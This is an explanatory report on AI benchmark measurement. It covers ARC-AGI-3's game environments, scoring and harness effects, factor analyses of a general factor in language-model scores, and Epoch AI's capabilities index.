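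The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from training models on puzzles that resemble the test. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how developers could do this even though the test puzzles are secret. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until it has seen millions of puzzles. As evidence, the report cites a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC, and its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much that data contributed to its score.

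ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, called environments. The foundation published 25 of them, keeps 55 for testing commercial models and reserves 55 for its competition. The test-taker sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the test-taker acts, so reflexes don't matter. Each environment has at least six levels, and later levels require combining lessons from earlier ones.

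Two checks in *ARC-AGI-3* are crude substitutes for generalization difficulty. Designers considered two environments probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed some lucky wins on the opening level. Both checks consider only the environments, but the developer-aware generalization in Chollet's formula also depends on what a particular model already knows.

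### Counting actions

The scoring rule compares the actions an AI system takes on a level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, the score is 100% for a system that takes 10 actions, 25% for one that takes 20, and 1% for one that takes 100. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and tool use don't lower the score. An unfinished level scores zero. Each environment's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on. The final score is the average over environments.

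In a six-level environment, the weights add up to 21. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. This is slightly higher than the 25% scored by a system that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best result among about ten people playing the environment for the first time, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April, the foundation changed the baseline to the median result among people who completed the level and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). An environment's score still can't exceed 100%.

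ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an early blind guess could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions, so a tight baseline partly rewarded luck. And a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

The same publication describes the human study, which tested 458 people in San Francisco. Participants came for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each environment, with the same information as the AI systems. They received about $130, plus $5 for each environment they solved. An environment entered the benchmark only if at least two people had completed it.

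### From below 1% to 100%

The first models scored close to zero under both sets of rules:

| Model | At launch | Technical report, April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, while GPT-5.4's score fell. A more lenient baseline cannot lower the score of an unchanged run, so something besides the scoring rule must have changed. The differences are too small to justify ranking the models.

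In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 and examined 160 recordings of play. The models often identified what an action did without working out what it was for. In one environment, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. Both models also mistook environments for games such as Tetris, Breakout or Frogger. Sometimes a model won the first level using a false theory and kept using it on the second.

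Scores rose quickly over the summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning between moves. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also got its score with software that uses the provider's own features.

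A model's score on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to its score on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was only slightly better on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. If both tests measured one general efficiency at learning, models this close on the first should not be 70 points apart on the second. The games in ARC-AGI-3 may require abilities that the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 don't, such as exploring, or some models may have been trained heavily on puzzles. The squared scoring also exaggerates gaps.

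### What the harness contributes

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It determines the model's memory, tools and instructions. GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from the same model with different harnesses.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness kept GPT-5.6's past moves and brief notes, but after every action it discarded the model's private reasoning, including the plans behind those moves. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 scored 38.3% on the public environments, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

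ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both conditions for each setting of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the provider's harness than with maximum effort on the standard one. Oddly, on the standard harness, it scored half as much with low effort as with none. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off writes its thoughts in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while a model using low effort reasons privately, and the harness doesn't keep that reasoning.

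Chollet's definition gives some guidance on which score to attribute to the model. In his formalism, a learner includes a stored state and a procedure for updating it after each step, so a harness that erases most of this state after every move tests a different learner. People in the human study also remembered their thinking from a moment earlier. On this view, the 99.9% is the better estimate of how efficiently Astra learns when it works as its developer intended.

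The foundation still has a reason to keep the standard harness, because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The foundation also believes that a generally intelligent system should manage with this interface by deciding for itself what to write down. But identical conditions can favour some models. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a low score under the standard harness may partly reflect an unfamiliar set-up.

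A harness can also raise a system's score by supplying knowledge about the test. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had built using three public environments, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public environments by replaying human moves. In the formula, such knowledge counts as priors. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet likewise rejects harnesses made for the benchmark, but accepts general settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates a "potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

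Comparisons over time should also use the same harness for each model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9%, from the provider's harness, with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, from the standard one. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The foundation now publishes the two kinds of score separately.

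### Is 100% the human level?

A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed that level. The average person scores below 100%, because each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, and anyone who fails a level scores zero on it.

ARC Prize published the results of 342 human attempts at the 25 public environments. In total, 145 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people succeeded in one environment, but only two of 14 did in another. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. *momom2's shortform* estimates 40% to 80%, based on values read off graphs. Either estimate would put Astra's 62.7% near or above the average tester, although OpenAI's figure is for the public environments and Astra's is for private ones.

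The entry rule also admits environments that most people fail. If each person had a 20% chance of finishing an environment, there would be a 62% chance that at least two out of ten would finish it. The foundation replies that its core claim is about what humans can do, and that at least two people, and typically five or more, completed every environment without preparation. The data support that claim, but they don't show that a typical person would score 100%.

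momom2 compares the contrast between "100%" for humans and "below 1%" for AI to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The objection is that squaring the ratio and giving later levels more weight push any system below the human baseline towards zero, so the score is informative only near human level. The foundation says it squares the ratio on purpose. Otherwise a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get 50%, and the score would separate near-human play less clearly from wasteful play.

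The squaring explains only part of the low scores at launch. To save money, the foundation stops a system when it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. (The system in the example that takes 100 actions against a person's 10 would be stopped at 50 and get nothing.) Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in total, so it completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. Counting completed levels would have given a higher score, but still one far below what people achieved.

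By September, the efficiency part of the score made little difference for the best model. With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even after they could solve the environments. It now says that once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The cap on scores hides how far a model exceeds the baseline, so the total can no longer separate the leading models.

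Counting actions also leaves out computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 environments, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's formula doesn't include computation either, though in 2019 he listed it as another kind of efficiency that testers might want to add.

Prior knowledge is a more serious gap. Chollet's rule for comparing two systems requires them to have similar priors, and nobody has measured Astra's. Avoiding words and cultural symbols excludes some prior knowledge, but the models in May clearly drew on video games, and the human testers had presumably played some too. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need few actions in a new one, just as the specialist in the worked example needed little experience. Astra's result therefore shows that it learned these games from less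 experience *in the test* than people did. It would be more intelligent by Chollet's definition only if it had not started with a much larger share of the solution.

The main safeguards against such practice are keeping the private environments secret and making them unlike the public ones. The foundation also watches the gap between public and private scores for signs of overfitting, but its documents are inconsistent about what gap to expect. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private environments as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public set as harder than the one used for commercial models.

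### After saturation

ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". This caution is fair, because Chollet's definition of intelligence applies to a scope of tasks, and 135 grid games are a small part of what people can learn. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a test. Nobody appears to have done the validity study Chollet called for in 2019, which would check whether ARC scores predict success at other activities.

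According to the technical report, the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and will probably need new versions as that gap changes. New versions keep the tests difficult, but scores on successive versions have no common scale.

The foundation is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already refer to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Counting actions against a human baseline will be harder for open-ended tasks, because they have no final level at which to stop counting.

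## A general factor in language model scores

Universal intelligence, the complexity tests and ARC each start from a definition of intelligence and derive a test from it. Psychologists have more often started with the tests, giving many of them to many people and looking at which scores go together. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spearman explained the pattern by a single latent variable, which he called g, for general intelligence.

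### How to extract the factor

Suppose a group has taken three tests, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.8. The analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. *Principal component analysis* then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most among the test-takers, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is

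(3 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. The result, 2.6, is the first *eigenvalue* of the table of correlations and makes up 87% of the total variance. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.2 each and describe how people's results differ between tests.

If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first component accounts for r + (1 − r)/k of the variance. With three uncorrelated tests, it still accounts for 33%, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

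*Factor analysis* is a related method that splits each score into a common part and a part specific to the test:

score = loading × factor + specific part

Under this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading is √0.8, or 0.89, and the factor explains 80% of the variance. Principal component analysis gives 87% for the same data because it does not separate out test-specific variance and includes some of it in the component.

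The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common rule is to keep those with eigenvalues above 1, the variance of a single test. *Parallel analysis* is stricter and keeps only factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those usually found in random data of the same size.

A general factor, like a norm-referenced score, describes how test-takers differ from one another but does not measure their level of ability. Ilić and Gignac point out that people often use "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level ability, whereas a general factor can appear in a population of systems at any level, including weak ones.

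### One cause or many

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity in test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that is supposed to cause it. Psychometric g is among the best-replicated findings in psychology. Factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and they predict school and job results. Psychological g is a theory. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that the mind has a great many elementary processes, and that tests correlate because each draws on a sample of these processes and the samples overlap.

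Suppose there are 100 independent processes, and each test score is the sum of a random 80 of them. Two tests share 64 processes on average, so they correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8. With three such tests, the first component explains about 87% of the variance, as in the example above, although no process is more general than any other. We therefore can't tell from the correlations which account is true. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, on Thomson's account, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only what it was meant to measure.

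A general factor in language model scores could have further explanations. Most models share one architecture and one training objective, which might amount to a common mechanism, but they also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Nearly every developer also tries to make each new model better than the last at everything.

### Three factors, then one

The first factor analysis of language models came from Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They took the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public benchmark collection. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for about 82% of the variance:

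| Factor | Share of variance | Correlation with model size (log scale) | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | 31% | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 17% | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Models given further training to follow requests (instruction tuning) were better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of a text. A single score would hide that difference. But 29 models are few for 27 tasks, and the statistical fit was poor. The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, which is consistent with a more general factor above them.

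Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The 12 tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning, and scores on them all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities below the general factor, in line with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy of human abilities, but a statistical model with that structure did not produce a usable solution. A model with a single factor fitted poorly. The one they accepted has a general factor that explains 66% of the variance, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and additional correlations within three pairs of tests.

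The general factor in people typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. Part of the difference comes from the tests. A language model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which reduces the noise in its scores and so raises the correlations between them. Even so, the six shortest tests, with at most 53 questions each, correlated at 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Because of this, Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that language models show achievement, meaning learned expertise, because nobody can be sure that the test problems are new to them. Krakauer describes the 2024 study as reaching that conclusion, but the study leaves the question open.

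*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained a larger share of the variance, 75%, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability, and also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### A second dimension

Epoch AI's capability index puts models on one scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the underlying scores to see what such a scale leaves out. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark listed had a positive weight on it. The second component, which was of borderline significance in a parallel analysis, had positive weights for tasks in which a model operates software and negative weights for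 video questions and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models. This may make models look more alike than complete data would, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The second component is still easy to interpret, because Anthropic had openly focused on software tasks.

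A clearer second dimension emerged when researchers included another kind of test. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) analyses individual questions rather than benchmark totals. It extends item response theory to several abilities, so each question can separate models along more than one dimension. The institute fitted it to the answers of 100 openly available models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labelling what any benchmark was meant to measure. The two dominant dimensions were general reasoning and safety.

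Most benchmarks' scores matched their stated purpose, but BBQ's did not. Developers use BBQ as a safety test for social stereotypes, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One of its questions concerns a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi. A model that confuses the two can answer incorrectly without relying on a stereotype, so a low score may reflect weak reasoning.

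The method predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on the model's average on that benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on unseen questions. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety collection, which favored finding a safety dimension. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

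### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in those results.

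The rise and fall in his title comes mainly from a smaller set of four benchmarks, without the science test, which he analysed separately for four periods:

| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
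| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The printed eigenvalues can't be right. With four benchmarks, the eigenvalues must add up to 4, but in the last period the first is 2.56 (64% of 4) and the second is printed as 1.88, which already makes 4.44. The printed values appear to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This can happen when software divides by n at one step and by n − 1 at another. Correcting for it reproduces the figures in Krakauer's appendix for the two middle periods. It also brings the second eigenvalue in the first period below 1, so only the last period still shows a second factor by the usual rule of counting eigenvalues above 1.

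Four models are too few to establish even that. With so few, the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component explaining roughly 60% of the variance on average. The reported 64% is barely higher. Krakauer himself says that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and that the second factor remains "suggestive".

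His better evidence comes from the five core benchmarks, where the first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, and argues that general progress cannot explain it because a period lasts only a few months. But the second period lasted 13 months, and scores on the competition mathematics benchmark rose by about 34 points a year across his data, so some of the 92% may come from comparing early models with later ones. He also doesn't test whether a difference of 15 points between two groups of seven could be due to chance. When he pooled the models, adding them one by one in order of release, the first component on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

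Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one capability at the expense of another. However, removing the component would produce nearly the same average through arithmetic alone. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming, which suggests two smaller groups of abilities.

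### Why the answers differ

The studies agree more than their counts of three, one and two factors suggest. All found mostly positive correlations. Ilić and Gignac needed a second factor to get an acceptable fit, and Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with each other. The remaining disagreement comes partly from the choice of benchmarks, as the safety dimension shows, and partly from the choice of models.

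The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate what each test item demands, argue that factor analysis depends on a stable population, which AI researchers, unlike psychologists, don't have. If every model in a sample can write grammatical English, or none can, a grammar test will not separate them and no grammar factor will appear. The factors can therefore change from one generation of models to the next even if the tests stay the same. Burnell and colleagues mostly studied models from 2022 and earlier, and none of the samples includes the leading models of autumn 2026.

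Language models can have only one to three capabilities and still have "jagged", or strangely uneven, abilities, because the number of factors describes how models differ from *each other*. The ADeLe Team also find these two claims inconsistent. But if all models are good at law exams and bad at counting objects in pictures, they are jagged compared with people, and no factor will reflect this.

Progress over time, by contrast, makes the general factor look stronger. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in school mathematics scores and 72% in graduate science scores. Even if the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, release date would make their scores correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in benchmarks whose results span several years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

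Time only partly explains these correlations, however. After Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark, all the correlations were still positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. Parallel analysis again supported only one factor.

Language models are also not independent of one another, since many on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac filtered out near-duplicates mainly by clustering similar scores and comparing names, which can miss models that have different names but are derived from the same original. Their 591 models may therefore provide much less independent information than 591 people would.

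### Separating size from capability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters (adjustable values), which can differ greatly even between models released on the same day. Psychologists don't have this problem, because no single design setting predicts most of a person's test scores.

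Kearns's *structured capabilities model* puts size at the start of a chain. The logarithm of a model's size helps determine its capabilities, and the capabilities determine its scores:

capability = weight × log(size) + individual deviation

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + benchmark-specific error

The transformation turns the S-shaped curve of the item response formula, which has a floor for guessing, into a straight line. The error term, which principal component analysis lacks, absorbs the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an unusual answer format, so that they don't distort the capability estimates.

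Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of swapped objects. Every version of the analysis allowed five factors. In a conventional factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was illusory.

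The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the structured model both transforms the scores and adds size. Kearns also fitted a version that transforms the scores but leaves out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Transforming the scores therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. In exploratory factor analysis, an analyst can also rotate several factors without changing the fit. Rotation redistributes the variance among them, so an even split doesn't prove that a general factor is absent.

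A more direct check in the same thesis points the other way. Kearns predicted each subtask score from model size alone and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Size explains part of the general factor, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one subtask still tend to do well on others. Some of this remaining correlation may also reflect scale, because the number of parameters doesn't account for how much data a model was trained on.

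Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the lower 80% of scores on the missing subtask to predict the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Its error was lower than that of principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

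His thesis also explains why a very strong general factor would make particular abilities hard to measure. Scores on a test of mathematical ability should correlate with scores on other mathematics tests (*convergent validity*), and less strongly with scores on a history quiz (*discriminant validity*). When scores on all tests correlate strongly, convergent validity is easy to show but discriminant validity is hard, and a high mathematics score may only show that a model is good at benchmarks in general.

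### Would a new ability come for free?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same correlations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Unlike in Thomson's account, the tests in the contingent world need not share any processes, because the developers' budgets are enough to make the scores rise together.

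In the deep world, a model with a high general score should also do well on a task nobody prepared it for. In the contingent world it might not, and the general factor would predict success only on the kinds of tasks developers had already worked on. Epoch AI takes the Claude models' strength in software and relative weakness in advanced mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. But developers might also buy such data because it improves performance on other tasks.

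Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret. A developer could avoid this problem by training copies of one model on different single skills and testing each copy on all the other skills. If the gains spread widely, that would be evidence for the deep world. This evidence would not rely on correlations across a changing population of models.

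## One capability scale from many benchmarks

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly enough that a single number per model can predict many of them. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. It cites this agreement as the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks. METR, a research nonprofit, also gives each model one number but expresses it in human working time.

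### Linking models that share no benchmark

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope is high when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

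Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An old model took only the easy benchmark, a new model took only the hard one, and a third model took both. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the old model's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0 and the middle model's 88% gives it a capability of 2. The middle model's 27% on the hard benchmark puts its capability 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model's 73% on the same benchmark puts its capability 1 above the difficulty, at 4. The old and new models are therefore 4 units apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

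This link is only as reliable as the middle model's results. If that model's developer had trained it on questions like those in the hard benchmark and it had scored 50% there, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 2, and the new model's estimated capability would drop to 3.

In the real data, many models link the benchmarks, and the slopes are unknown too. The paper's fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and excluded models with three or fewer results. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to bring the predicted scores closer to the real ones. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models score near zero on them, and near-zero scores give little information about how far a benchmark is beyond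 a model's capability. Epoch AI reports that the public index now uses 41 benchmarks.

### What ten points mean

The benchmark scores determine neither the zero of the scale nor its unit, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes changes no prediction. The paper settles the matter by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper's capabilities for these two models are 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 of the paper's units correspond to 20 points:

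index ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (capability − 1.81)

The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since refitted the index with more data. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to 125, while the index listed the model at 126 in September 2026.

Ten points are therefore about 0.42 units. On WinoGrande, which has a slope of 1, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.42), or 1.5, and raises a score of 50% to 60%. The same gain raises the odds much more on a steeper benchmark. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 nano with an index value of 138.8 and a FrontierMath score of 8%, and a version of GPT-5 mini with 142.0 and 19%. The odds nearly tripled over those three points, whereas three points on WinoGrande would raise a score of 8% only to 9%. A slope estimated from two models is very rough, but the difference between the two benchmarks is large.

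Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As with other item response scores, equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than a model at 100.

### Fourteen points a year

These are some of the models that held the record when they came out, as the index stood on 1 September 2026:

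| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 record-holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Earlier record-holders without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. The uncertainty intervals are wide compared with the gaps between successive records. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by less than a point, with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

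In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that 174 is above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. That trend gives 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's score is just below the top of that interval, and one such model is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

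### Scores that move after the test

Some of the excess may also come from re-estimated scores. Lee first reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra, less than a point above the trend line for early September, and its score later rose to 169. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with it.

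A model's score can change when Epoch AI adds new results for that model. It can also shift slightly when its own results stay the same, because each update fits all models and benchmarks together. Scores also depend on the estimated capability gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because the scale holds those two models' scores fixed. For example, Fable 5.2 scores 174, which is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new data shrank the estimated gap between the two fixed models by 5% but left the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2 unchanged, each point would represent less capability and Fable 5.2 would rise to 176. Such a change has a larger effect on models further above GPT-5.

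A different set of benchmarks also produces a different scale. Anthropic discussed its own version of the index in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Readers comparing two index values should therefore take both from the same fit.

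### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The index estimates difficulty from the scores of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead uses how long a task takes people with relevant expertise. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long these people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR applies this to its current set of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, with the same instructions and automatic scoring as the AI systems. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations. METR could not get valid measurements for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it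 used an expert's figure for those.

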